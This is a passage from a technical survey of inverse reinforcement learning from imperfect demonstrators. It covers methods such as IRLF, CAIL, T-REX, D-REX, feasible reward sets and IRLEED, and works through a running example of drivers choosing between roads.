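For example, suppose the route over a bridge takes 10 minutes when the bridge is open and 30 when it is closed, and the ring road always takes 18. The bridge is open on only 30% of days, so the bridge route takes 24 minutes on average, yet one driver always chooses it. The driver may wrongly believe the bridge is open on more than 60% of days, or may know the true figure and enjoy the view enough to accept six extra minutes.

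The driver's choices fit both explanations equally well, so which one the learner prefers depends on λ. A belief in 60% lowers the average log-probability of what happened at the bridge by 0.18 per trip, compared with the correct belief. When λ is near zero, the penalty for this is almost nothing, and the learner can attribute the choice to a false belief. When λ = 10, the penalty is 1.8 per trip, which makes a reward for using the bridge the better explanation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that reward and beliefs are hard to separate, and say that their prior only partly solves the problem.

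Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in large values of λ, which force the learned transition probabilities to be accurate wherever the record has data but leave them free elsewhere. In those unfamiliar situations, training pushes the probabilities to make the learner's own plans look bad. The learner therefore plans for bad outcomes there and tends to stay close to what the expert did. Wei and colleagues report that their algorithms outperformed earlier methods for learning from a fixed record in simulated robot control.

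The method has no separate term for a demonstrator's reward bias. If the driver takes the bridge for the view and other people care only about time, a large λ makes the view part of the learned reward, and a small λ allows the learner to mistake the preference for ignorance about the bridge. Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner's return can differ from the expert's, but this is useful only if the expert's behaviour is worth matching.

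## What can be recovered when no demonstrator is good?

A learner can estimate reliability from the record alone only if good behaviour is common or stands out in some other way. Suppose three drivers make equal numbers of trips between two roads and take the better road 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The pooled share is 30%, so maximum-entropy IRL estimates a reward gap of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and ranks the worse road higher. Giving each driver a separate β doesn't correct this, because the same gap fits the record perfectly with βs of 1.64, 1.00 and 0.48, which makes the worst driver look the most reliable.

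Maximum likelihood rewards frequent behaviour, as Kim and colleagues warn. Three drivers who preferred the other road could leave the same record, so the learner needs outside information about the drivers' quality, though it may not need much. If someone reports that the third driver does better than the first, the better road must be the one the third driver takes more often than the first does.

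### Labelled failures

The simplest outside information is a label that marks a demonstration as a failure. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extend maximum-entropy IRL to learn from a set of successes $D$ and a set of failures $F$. Their method, IRLF, looks for a policy that matches the average features of the successes and differs from those of the failures. The reward has two sets of weights, $R(s,a) = (\theta_D+\theta_F)\cdot f(s,a)$. In each round, the learner computes the soft policy π for the current reward and then updates both sets, using a step size $c$ for the first:

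$$\theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D + c\,\big[\hat\mu_D - \mu_D(\pi)\big], \qquad \theta_F \leftarrow \frac{\mu_F(\pi) - \hat\mu_F}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_D$ and $\hat\mu_F$ are the average features of the successes and failures, and $\mu_D(\pi)$ and $\mu_F(\pi)$ are the policy's feature expectations from the same starting states. The first update comes from maximum-entropy IRL. The second rewards a feature if the policy has more of it than the failures do and penalises it if the policy has less. λ starts large, so that the learner ignores the failures at first, and shrinks in later rounds.

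Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF in a simulated grid where a robot must reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one version, the successful agent tried only to reach the target and the failing agent tried only to hit the obstacle. IRLF was better than maximum-entropy IRL at both reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle. In a harder version, the failing agent also headed for the target, and IRLF still learned the successful agent's task better. In a version where the successful agent avoided the obstacle, the reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL was flat around the obstacle, while IRLF's reward had a clear dip there.

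They also recorded 47 trajectories of an expert steering a real robot politely around people, and 59 of someone deliberately driving badly in a simulator. They didn't know the true reward, so they fitted one to each set, treated the two fitted rewards as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF again did better, but this tests how well it recovers the rewards of simulated agents that follow the maximum-entropy model, not those of the people who drove the robot.

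IRLF still requires the policy to match the features of the demonstrations labelled as successes exactly, so if those demonstrations are mediocre, the learned policy will match their mediocre features. Once IRLF has converged, its combined weights satisfy the same condition as those of maximum-entropy IRL, so the failures can only determine what the successes do not. The failures can also speed up learning, which matters because the experiments stopped after 30 or 60 rounds.

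### Confidence scores

A score can give more detail than a label. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that a judge gives some of the recorded state–action pairs a confidence score $r(x)$, the probability that the pair $x$ came from an optimal policy. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of pairs in the whole record and α is the share that came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of optimal behaviour:

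$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose a tenth of the trips come from a driver who always takes the better road, and the rest come from drivers who take it 20% of the time. Then 28% of all trips are on the better road. Each of these should get a score of 0.1/0.28 = 0.36, and each trip on the worse road should get a score of 0. Weighting the trips by these scores leaves only those on the better road, although 72% of the recorded trips are on the worse one.

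The result is sensitive to the scores. If the judge gives trips on the worse road a score of 0.1 instead of 0, the better road's share of the weighted record falls from 100% to 58%. The formula also needs some optimal behaviour in the record, because without it α is zero and there is nothing to reweight.

Scoring every pair would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues train a classifier to predict the missing scores. A pair with a score of 0.36 counts as 0.36 of a good example and 0.64 of a bad one. With a loss $\ell$ and a classifier output $g$, the average loss is

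$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\ell(g) + (1-r)\,\ell(-g)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\ell(g)-\ell(-g))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(-g)\big].$$

The last term doesn't involve the score, so the learner can also estimate it from unscored pairs. Neither of the paper's two methods estimates the true reward. The first, 2IWIL, uses the predicted scores as weights in generative adversarial imitation learning. The second, IC-GAIL, mixes the learner's behaviour with the bad part of the record and trains the learner until the mixture resembles the whole record. IC-GAIL learned more slowly but ended with better policies.

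Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, object that scores depend on the judge, since a cautious person will score the same demonstration lower than an optimist. Their method, CAIL, needs only a ranking of a few trajectories, and it learns a weight for every recorded pair through two nested problems. The inner problem is to imitate the weighted record. The outer problem is to choose weights that make the result agree with the ranking. Each round has three steps:

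1. Make a trial update of the imitator with the current weights.
2. Change the weights in the direction that would have made the trial result agree better with the ranking.
3. Discard the trial and update the imitator with the new weights.

Zhang and colleagues built CAIL on adversarial IRL, which learns a reward together with a policy. They report that CAIL outperformed other imitation methods on simulated and real robots, even when none of the demonstrations was optimal. This is possible because CAIL can select the good parts of several flawed trajectories.

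They also prove that the disagreement with the ranking never increases from one round to the next. However, the proof assumes that imitating the weighted record and satisfying the ranking pull the imitator in similar directions, which is much of what needs to be shown. They then prove that the slope of the ranking loss with respect to the weights approaches zero. This does not guarantee the best weights, because the slope can also be zero at weights that are only better than nearby ones.

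### Learning a reward from rankings

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns the reward directly from ranked trajectories. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the sum of the learned rewards along a trajectory τ. The probability that a judge prefers $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is a Boltzmann model with two options, applied to the judge's choice instead of the demonstrator's, so the judge has to be reliable but the demonstrators don't. T-REX trains a neural network to maximise the likelihood of all the rankings, mostly by comparing short clips from the trajectories. It needs neither the demonstrators' actions nor a planner. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that earns a high learned reward.

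With the three poor drivers, the third driver's average reward exceeds the first's by 0.2Δ, where Δ is the gap in reward between the roads. The likelihood of the correct ranking keeps rising however large Δ becomes. The learner therefore prefers the better road, even though every driver usually takes the worse one, but it can't determine the size of the gap from the ranking.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each, taken from a program at different stages of its training. The best policy scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games. In another test, novice human players supplied the demonstrations, and T-REX outperformed the best of them in three of five games.

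T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise comparisons. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, their rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The order in which a learning program produced its trajectories also worked as a rough ranking in the robot tasks.

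### Making rankings by adding noise

Someone still has to rank the demonstrations for T-REX. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, avoid this with a method called D-REX, which makes its own ranking:

1. Clone a policy from the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the cloned policy with several levels of noise. At noise level $n$, it acts at random with probability $n$.
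3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX.

The outside information is now an assumption that adding noise makes the behaviour worse. Suppose the cloned policy takes the right action with probability $b$, and a fraction $n$ of its actions are replaced with random ones, which are almost never right because there are so many to choose from. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is then about $T\,[1-b(1-n)]$. A clone that is right 60% of the time makes on average 40 mistakes in 100 steps without noise, and about 70 when half of its actions are random.

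The assumption fails for the three poor drivers. Their cloned policy takes the better road 30% of the time, and noise moves this share towards 50%. More noise therefore improves the behaviour, so D-REX ranks the trajectories the wrong way round and learns a reward that favours the worse road. D-REX can work with demonstrators who aren't good, provided they are better than chance.

The table compares both methods with the best demonstration they learned from. The two experiments used different demonstrations, so the scores don't show which method is better:

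| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

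D-REX also outperformed the best demonstration in both simulated robot tasks, by 77% and 418%, so it did so in eight of nine tasks overall. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires knowing the true score.

The Q*bert scores are weak evidence of the quality of the learned reward. T-REX's reward correlated poorly with the true score there, but its policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's reward favoured long games without a clear winner, like those in the better demonstrations.

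D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores how much performance drops at each one. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes a successor that infers from the data how noise affects performance. It outperformed D-REX by 87.5% on average in three robot tasks.

### When a learner can beat its demonstrators

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrators. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, and it differs from the true reward by at most $e$ in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\bar J$ the demonstrators' average return. The learner beats that average if

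$$J(\pi^*) - \bar J \;>\; \max_k\big|\mu_k(\pi^*)-\mu_k(\hat\pi)\big| + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how much the demonstrators lose compared with the best policy, and the right side is the most the learner can lose. The first term on the right covers differences in behaviour, measured by the feature expectations $\mu_k$. The second covers errors in the learned reward, which can add up over a trajectory. With γ = 0.95 and $e$ = 0.01, the second term is 0.4. Worse demonstrators make the condition easier to meet, provided the learned reward is still accurate. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because it depends on the true reward.

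Rankings help make the reward accurate because each one rules out some rewards. If the reward is linear in the features, preferring $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ means that $\theta\cdot[f(\tau_j)-f(\tau_i)] > 0$, which cuts the space of possible weights in two. Brown and colleagues calculate that $k$ random comparisons leave only $2^{-k}$ of the wrong rewards, so ten would remove 99.9%. This assumes that about half the comparisons contradict each wrong reward. A reward that is almost right is consistent with nearly every comparison, so the last errors take many more comparisons to remove.

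An incomplete ranking can also mislead the learner. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated using three roads, of which only the first has any value. One driver always takes the first road, two drivers take it 1% of the time and the second road otherwise, and a fourth always takes the third road. The ranking places each of the first three drivers above the fourth but doesn't compare the three with each other. If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, maximizing the T-REX likelihood puts all the reward on the second road, because two of the three comparisons favour it. Adding the two missing comparisons, which rank the first driver above the second and third drivers, moves all the reward to the first road. The example is therefore more an argument for complete rankings than against T-REX.

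Kim and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Two demonstrators can be equally good overall but have different specialities, and a ranking does not capture that difference.

### Suboptimal drivers who narrow the rewards around an optimal one

Someone might know roughly how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, rather than how the demonstrators rank. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the feasible reward set when one expert is optimal and each of the others falls short by at most a known amount. It doesn't choose a single reward from the set.

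For example, an optimal driver takes the ring road and another driver takes the centre. The first driver's choice alone shows that the ring road is at least as good, but its advantage could be a minute or an hour. If the second driver is known to lose at most 3 minutes per trip, the advantage is between 0 and 3 minutes.

In general, every reward that makes the first expert optimal has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a).$$

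The terms with $V$ are potential shaping, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The quantity $\zeta(s,a) \ge 0$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the optimal expert's choice, and it is zero for actions that this expert takes. Suppose demonstrator $i$ loses at most $b_i$ from any starting state. Poiani and colleagues prove that this adds one linear constraint for each starting state $s_0$:

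$$\sum_s d_i(s \mid s_0)\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a) \;\le\; b_i,$$

where $d_i(s\mid s_0)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$. The left side adds up the losses from the demonstrator's mistakes. If a driver passes a junction once per trip, takes the wrong road there half the time and loses at most 3 minutes per trip, the wrong road can cost at most 6 minutes.

A suboptimal demonstrator is most informative when they behave very differently from the optimal one and still lose little. A demonstrator who copies the optimal expert adds no information, and neither does a bound on the loss so loose that every policy meets it. The constraints are all upper limits on losses, so a constant reward always satisfies them.

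The extra information also requires extra data. Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner can ask what would happen, and what each expert would do, in any situation it chooses. With $S$ states, estimating the feasible set to within an error of $e$ with probability $1-\delta$ can require a number of queries of the order of

$$\frac{q^2\,S\,\ln(1/\delta)}{e^2\,\pi_{\min}}, \qquad q = \frac{\max_i b_i}{\pi_{\min}} < 1,$$

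where $\pi_{\min}$ reflects how rarely the suboptimal experts take some of their actions. Rare actions are costly because the limit on ζ divides the bound by the action's probability, so a small error in that probability changes the limit a lot. The requirement comes on top of the usual one for a single expert. Sampling every situation equally often is close to the best possible strategy when the suboptimal experts are good enough, with no bound above $\pi_{\min}$.

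### Feasible rewards without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared bound $b_k$ on their suboptimality gap, and the learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that the return is simply $r\cdot d_k$. A reward $r$ is feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

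$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - r\cdot d_k \;\le\; b_k \quad\text{for every } k,$$

$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The second line forces $v$ to be at least the best achievable value in every state. The first line then limits the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard solver can handle them. They contain no β and no assumption about how people make mistakes.

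Suppose a driver chooses between the ring road, the centre and the harbour road, and only the ring road has any value. Driver 1 takes the ring road 40% of the time and the centre 60%. Driver 2 takes the ring road 40% of the time and the harbour road 60%. Both lose 0.6 under the true reward, and 0.6 is also their declared bound. The table shows how much they lose under various rewards:

| Reward for ring road, centre, harbour | Loss of driver 1 | Loss of driver 2 | Feasible |
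|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (the truth) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, ¾, ¼ | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |

Together, the two poor drivers' habits rule out rewards that either driver's habits alone would allow. Driver 1's habits suggest that the centre is the best road, and the reward in the second row would explain them well. But driver 2 never goes through the centre and would lose far more than 0.6 under that reward. Driver 1's habits likewise rule out the reward that driver 2's suggest.

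The last two rows show how much uncertainty remains. From the set, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy they assume to be bad. With random choice as the baseline, this rule selects the true reward here.

But the rule's choice again depends on how many drivers behave the same way. If two more drivers behave exactly like driver 1, the feasible set stays the same, because their constraints duplicate driver 1's. On average, the demonstrators now take the centre 45% of the time and the ring road 40%, and the rule selects a reward of 0.71 for the centre and 0.29 for the ring road. Maximum-entropy IRL would also rank the centre first on this record.

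The declared bounds matter just as much. With bounds of 1 instead of 0.6, every reward is feasible. Bounds of 0.5 make the true reward infeasible, and the learner would not detect the error because the flat reward is always feasible. Kim and colleagues suggest two extra constraints that exclude flat rewards. One requires the best action to be strictly better than any action that no demonstrator takes. The other uses known differences between demonstrators, for instance that driver 1 earns at least 0.1 more than driver 2.

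### Two guarantees of recovery

Kim and colleagues measure how much the feasible set can still mislead by taking the reward in it under which the truly optimal policy looks worst. $G$ is that policy's suboptimality gap under this reward, and it is zero if the policy is optimal under every reward in the set. In the three-road example, $G$ is 0.75 (last row of the table). Both of their theorems assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward the learner is trying to recover.

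The first theorem covers demonstrators who come close to optimal behaviour, at least as a group. Let $d^*$ describe the optimal policy, and let $d$ and $b$ be the behaviour and the bound of any weighted average of the demonstrators. Then

$$G \;\le\; \min_{(d,\,b)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1 + b\big\}.$$

Under any feasible reward, an average of demonstrators loses at most the average of their bounds. Since no reward is larger than 1, the optimal policy's return can be lower than that average's return by at most $\|d-d^*\|_1$. For the two poor drivers, every average takes the ring road 40% of the time, so the total bound is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, which is useless because $G$ can never exceed 1.

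The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Take any wrong reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ under which the optimal policy really is optimal, such that

$$(\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^* - d_k) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b_k - \delta \;\le\; \mathrm{SubOpt}(r', d_k) \;\le\; b_k.$$

If this is possible for every such $\tilde r$, then $G \le \delta$. The proof splits the demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward into three parts:

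$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d_k) = \underbrace{\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^*)}_{>\,\delta} + \underbrace{(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)}_{>\,0} + \underbrace{\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d_k)}_{\ge\, b_k-\delta} \;>\; b_k.$$

The demonstrator would exceed the declared bound, so $\tilde r$ is not feasible. To rule out a wrong reward this way, the optimal policy must beat some demonstrator by nearly that demonstrator's full bound, even under the wrong reward. In the three-road example, the reward in the last row gives the optimal policy a return of zero, less than either driver earns, so neither driver can be used to rule it out in this way, and it remains feasible.

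This theorem shows that recovery is possible when each demonstrator is competent at a different part of the task. It also requires accurate bounds on the demonstrators' losses. A bound that exceeds a demonstrator's real loss by more than δ does not meet the theorem's condition, and one that is too small may rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough, but they do not show how to find them or how to check the condition without knowing the optimal policy.

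### The grid and language-model experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts to the goal. Demonstrators used the portals they knew and otherwise took the best route without portals. In the first test, each new demonstrator knew one portal more than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the second, every demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows the suboptimality gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

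| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second test, no demonstrator is good. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators don't know the shortcut, so a learner that follows the majority would learn to ignore the shortcut. The feasible-set method still recovered a nearly correct reward, but adding demonstrators barely helped maximum-entropy IRL.

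The comparison is weaker as evidence about trustworthiness, because every demonstrator had the same declared bound (0.1) and the same β (1). Neither method had any information about which demonstrators were better, even in the first test, where they ranged from poor to optimal. Kim and colleagues did not test a method that learns reliability, such as IRLEED. They left out ranking methods because the setup provides no strict ranking, but report that those methods did worse than the two they compared.

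Fixing β at 1 may also have hurt maximum-entropy IRL, because the rewards had to sum to one over about 2,000 state-action pairs. With rewards that small, a much higher β might have better described the simulated demonstrators, who followed planned routes.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the other four. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool name, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

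The feasible-set method averaged 0.702 over different numbers of demonstrators, rising from 0.637 with one to 0.752 with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, so it usually favoured the wrong answer. For any given tool, four of the five demonstrators wrote the placeholder, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour had little basis for rating the correct name highly.

Besides its constraints, the feasible-set method had information here that maximum-entropy IRL lacked. Its training objective compared the demonstrators with a baseline answer that used the placeholder for every tool, which gave the learner an example of a bad answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this comparison from that of the declared bounds. The large model only approximates the method, since training penalises constraint violations instead of ruling them out, so the theorems don't strictly apply.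 It learns an advantage, an estimate of how much worse each action is than the best one, rather than a separate reward function.

The researchers chose the declared bound of 0.1 in both experiments. For users who don't know the right bounds, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. But measuring that performance requires some other evidence of what good behaviour is, and a user with only poor demonstrators may not have any.

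## Can behaviour alone separate an expert's mistakes from an expert's goals?

A driver who crosses the city centre every day, although the ring road is six minutes faster, may enjoy the centre or may be wrong about the traffic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no record of behaviour, however long, can show which explanation is right without further assumptions.

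### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure by which a person turns a reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Ordinary IRL assumes that it knows the planner and looks for the reward. If the planner is unknown too, the learner has one observed policy and two unknowns. For a driver who takes the ring road on 90% of trips, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

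| Planner | Reward of the ring road minus the centre | Predicted share on the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice with β = 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Boltzmann choice with β = −1, which favours the worse road | −2.20 | 90% |
| A habit that ignores the reward | Any number | 90% |

The second row describes someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want. A reviewer's summary of the paper, published by the NeurIPS conference in 2018, describes this case as a planner that optimises the exact opposite of the true reward.

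Observing the same person in new environments resolves some ambiguities in IRL, but it can't distinguish a reward $R$ from its negative $-R$ when the planner is also unknown. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $p'(R) = p(-R)$. Then $p'(-R) = p(R)$ in every environment, so the pair $(p', -R)$ always predicts the same behaviour as $(p, R)$.

Even an experiment does not distinguish the two pairs. Suppose the city puts a toll on the ring road that is as bad as one minute of delay. The driver in the first row now takes the ring road 76.8% of the time. The driver in the second row has the opposite reward in every respect, so they enjoy paying the toll. But they also favour whichever option is worse by their own reward, so they too take the ring road 76.8% of the time.

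### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A simplicity prior favours pairs that a shorter computer program can describe. It favours the original pair over the reversed pair by only a small factor, because the reversed pair needs just two extra minus signs. New data never changes that factor.

Another rival explanation can be simpler than the truth. It pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so it treats every mistake as intentional. Any program that describes the true planner and reward can also generate the person's behaviour, so a short addition turns it into a description of this rival, and the length of that addition doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. The rival may also have a much shorter description of its own, because it doesn't have to record which actions were mistakes.

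Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that even a reasonable simplicity prior can't separate the true pair from others that lead to high regret, meaning a large loss of true reward for anyone who acts on them.

A later blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. Data will never change the theories' relative probability, but this makes no practical difference because either can be used for prediction. The choice between rewards does matter in practice, because a navigation system designed to help the driver has to act on one of them, and the rewards in the first two rows of the table would lead it to recommend opposite roads.

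### Assumptions that restore inference

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner needs simple "normative" assumptions, which it can't derive from observation alone. Such an assumption can be modest, for example that the driver dislikes the toll exactly as much as one minute of delay. The log-odds of the ring road fell from 2.20 to 1.20, so under that assumption one minute changes them by 1. This gives β = 1 and an advantage of 2.20 minutes for the ring road, and it rules out the reversed driver.

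The toll still measures only the reward the driver pursues. Someone who thinks the ring road is a minute faster than it is reacts to the toll in the same way as someone who would accept an extra minute to use it. The learner could find such an error by using trips with a known goal. If a driver who has to reach a hospital as fast as possible heads for a bridge that is usually closed, they are probably wrong about the bridge. The learner can then allow for this error on the driver's private trips, provided the driver plans both kinds of trip in the same way.

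In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's planner. To get around the impossibility result, they either gave it some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes produced better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and its errors worsened the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias improved them.

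The methods for weighing demonstrators also rely on normative assumptions, though their inventors seldom use that term. Robust Bayesian IRL and IRLEED restrict β to non-negative values, which rules out the reversed driver. IRLEED must also determine how much of each person's behaviour to attribute to a bias.

### A mistake that everyone shares

As the earlier derivation showed, IRLEED's squared penalty makes the estimated biases average zero, even if the true biases do not. The estimated shared reward θ is then the average of the rewards $u_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$ that the demonstrators appear to pursue. If the precisions are fixed, the penalty is light and there is enough data to determine every $u_i$, the estimate of θ therefore includes the demonstrators' average mistake.

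As an example, let the first feature be time saved and the second be use of a certain bridge. The true reward is (1, 0), so only time matters. Two drivers both overrate the bridge, with biases of (0, 1) and (0, 0.5):

| | True bias | Reward pursued | Bias that IRLEED estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.25) |
| Driver 2 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.25) |
| Shared reward | – | – | (1, 0.75) |

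IRLEED's estimate of the goal includes most of the mistake the two drivers share. Its estimates also imply that driver 2 underrates the bridge and that the two drivers are equally far from the truth, although driver 2 is half as far from it as driver 1.

The error can change which route scores best. For example, suppose one route has features (1, 0) and another, over the bridge, has features (0.6, 1). Under the true reward, the first route scores 1 and the bridge route scores 0.6. Under the learned reward, the first route still scores 1, but the bridge route scores 1.35.

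Recording more drivers removes only the part of the bias that varies from person to person. The grid-world tests of Beliaev and Pedarsani did not include a mistake that people tended to share, because the biases had a mean of zero. In the least accurate setting, each demonstrator's bias on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over the five demonstrators had a standard deviation of only 0.22. With more demonstrators, the average bias would have approached zero, but if the biases had a mean of 0.5, it would have approached 0.5.

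Beliaev and Pedarsani use the squared penalty in the neural-network version of IRLEED and describe none for the grid worlds. In the grid worlds, the learner first fitted θ until it stopped changing, then updated the biases and precisions, and went through this cycle twice. This procedure also fails to separate a mistake that all the experts share from their goals. If every expert has the same bias and the same β, the first fit of θ explains the record completely, so the gradient for every bias is zero and the whole mistake stays in θ.

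Beliaev and Pedarsani suggest trying other penalties in future work. One candidate is the absolute size of each component of the bias, which would make θ the median of the $u_i$ instead of the mean. If one driver in three overrates the bridge by 1 and the others are right, the squared penalty gives (1, 0.33) and the absolute penalty gives the correct (1, 0). The absolute penalty helps when most drivers are right about each feature. When most are wrong, the learner needs outside information, such as the identity of one unbiased driver. Fixing that driver's bias at zero would recover both θ and the other drivers' biases.

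### When ILEED's policy is unique

ILEED, which clones a policy instead of learning a reward, has a similar problem with noise. A cautious policy followed by skilled people can look exactly like a decisive policy followed by less skilled people.

The three-state example from the earlier discussion of ILEED shows how the learner can sometimes tell an expert's mistakes from its goals. In state 1, the true policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the two demonstrators have expertise of 1 and 1/7. A policy that always takes the first action fits their behaviour in this state equally well if their expertise is instead 0.7 and 0.1.

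Only the behaviour in state 2 rules out this alternative, because state 2 requires the skills for both state 1 and state 3. Lowering demonstrator 1's expertise in state 1 to 0.7 means lowering the skill for that state from 50 to 0.85. With a score of −1.79 on the skill for state 3, demonstrator 1's expertise in state 2 would then be only 0.28. Demonstrator 1 would take the first action there at least 24% of the time, but the record shows no such choice.

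Beliaev and colleagues turn this into a general condition. As before, $x(s)$ stands for the skills that a state requires and $\rho_i(s)$ for demonstrator $i$'s expertise there. Let $L(\rho) = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The true policy is the only one that maximises the likelihood if every state $s_0$ is linked to some other states by

$$x(s_0) = a_1 x(s_1) + \dots + a_r x(s_r),$$

and no constants $C_0,\dots,C_r$ with $C_0 \ne 1$ satisfy

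$$L\big(\rho_i(s_0)/C_0\big) = \sum_{k=1}^r a_k\, L\big(\rho_i(s_k)/C_k\big) \quad\text{for every demonstrator } i.$$

Each $C_k$ is the factor by which a rival policy would have to lower every demonstrator's expertise in state $k$. In the example, this factor is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 in state 1. Each extra demonstrator adds an equation but no new constant, which makes it harder for a rival policy to satisfy all the equations.

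The proof assumes that the learner already knows the true skill requirements, which ILEED normally has to estimate. It also assumes that every demonstrator visits every state and that all errors are uniformly random. Under these assumptions, the learner only has to estimate the amount of noise. If all drivers favour the same wrong exit, their errors are not uniformly random, and the condition does not prevent the learner from treating that exit as the good policy.

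### Good and bad labels the wrong way round

LEOS-IL, which learns a score for each action rather than the true reward, faces two versions of the problem, because different mixtures of a good and a bad policy can fit the same record. Suppose two drivers take the ring road on 70% and 40% of their trips. Several combinations of policies and shares reproduce these numbers:

| Good policy's use of the ring road | Bad policy's use of the ring road | Driver 1's share of good actions | Driver 2's share of good actions |
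|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Pan and colleagues rule out combinations like the second by assuming that the record contains "anchor points", actions that are certainly good and others that are certainly bad. If both policies use both roads, neither road can be an anchor point.

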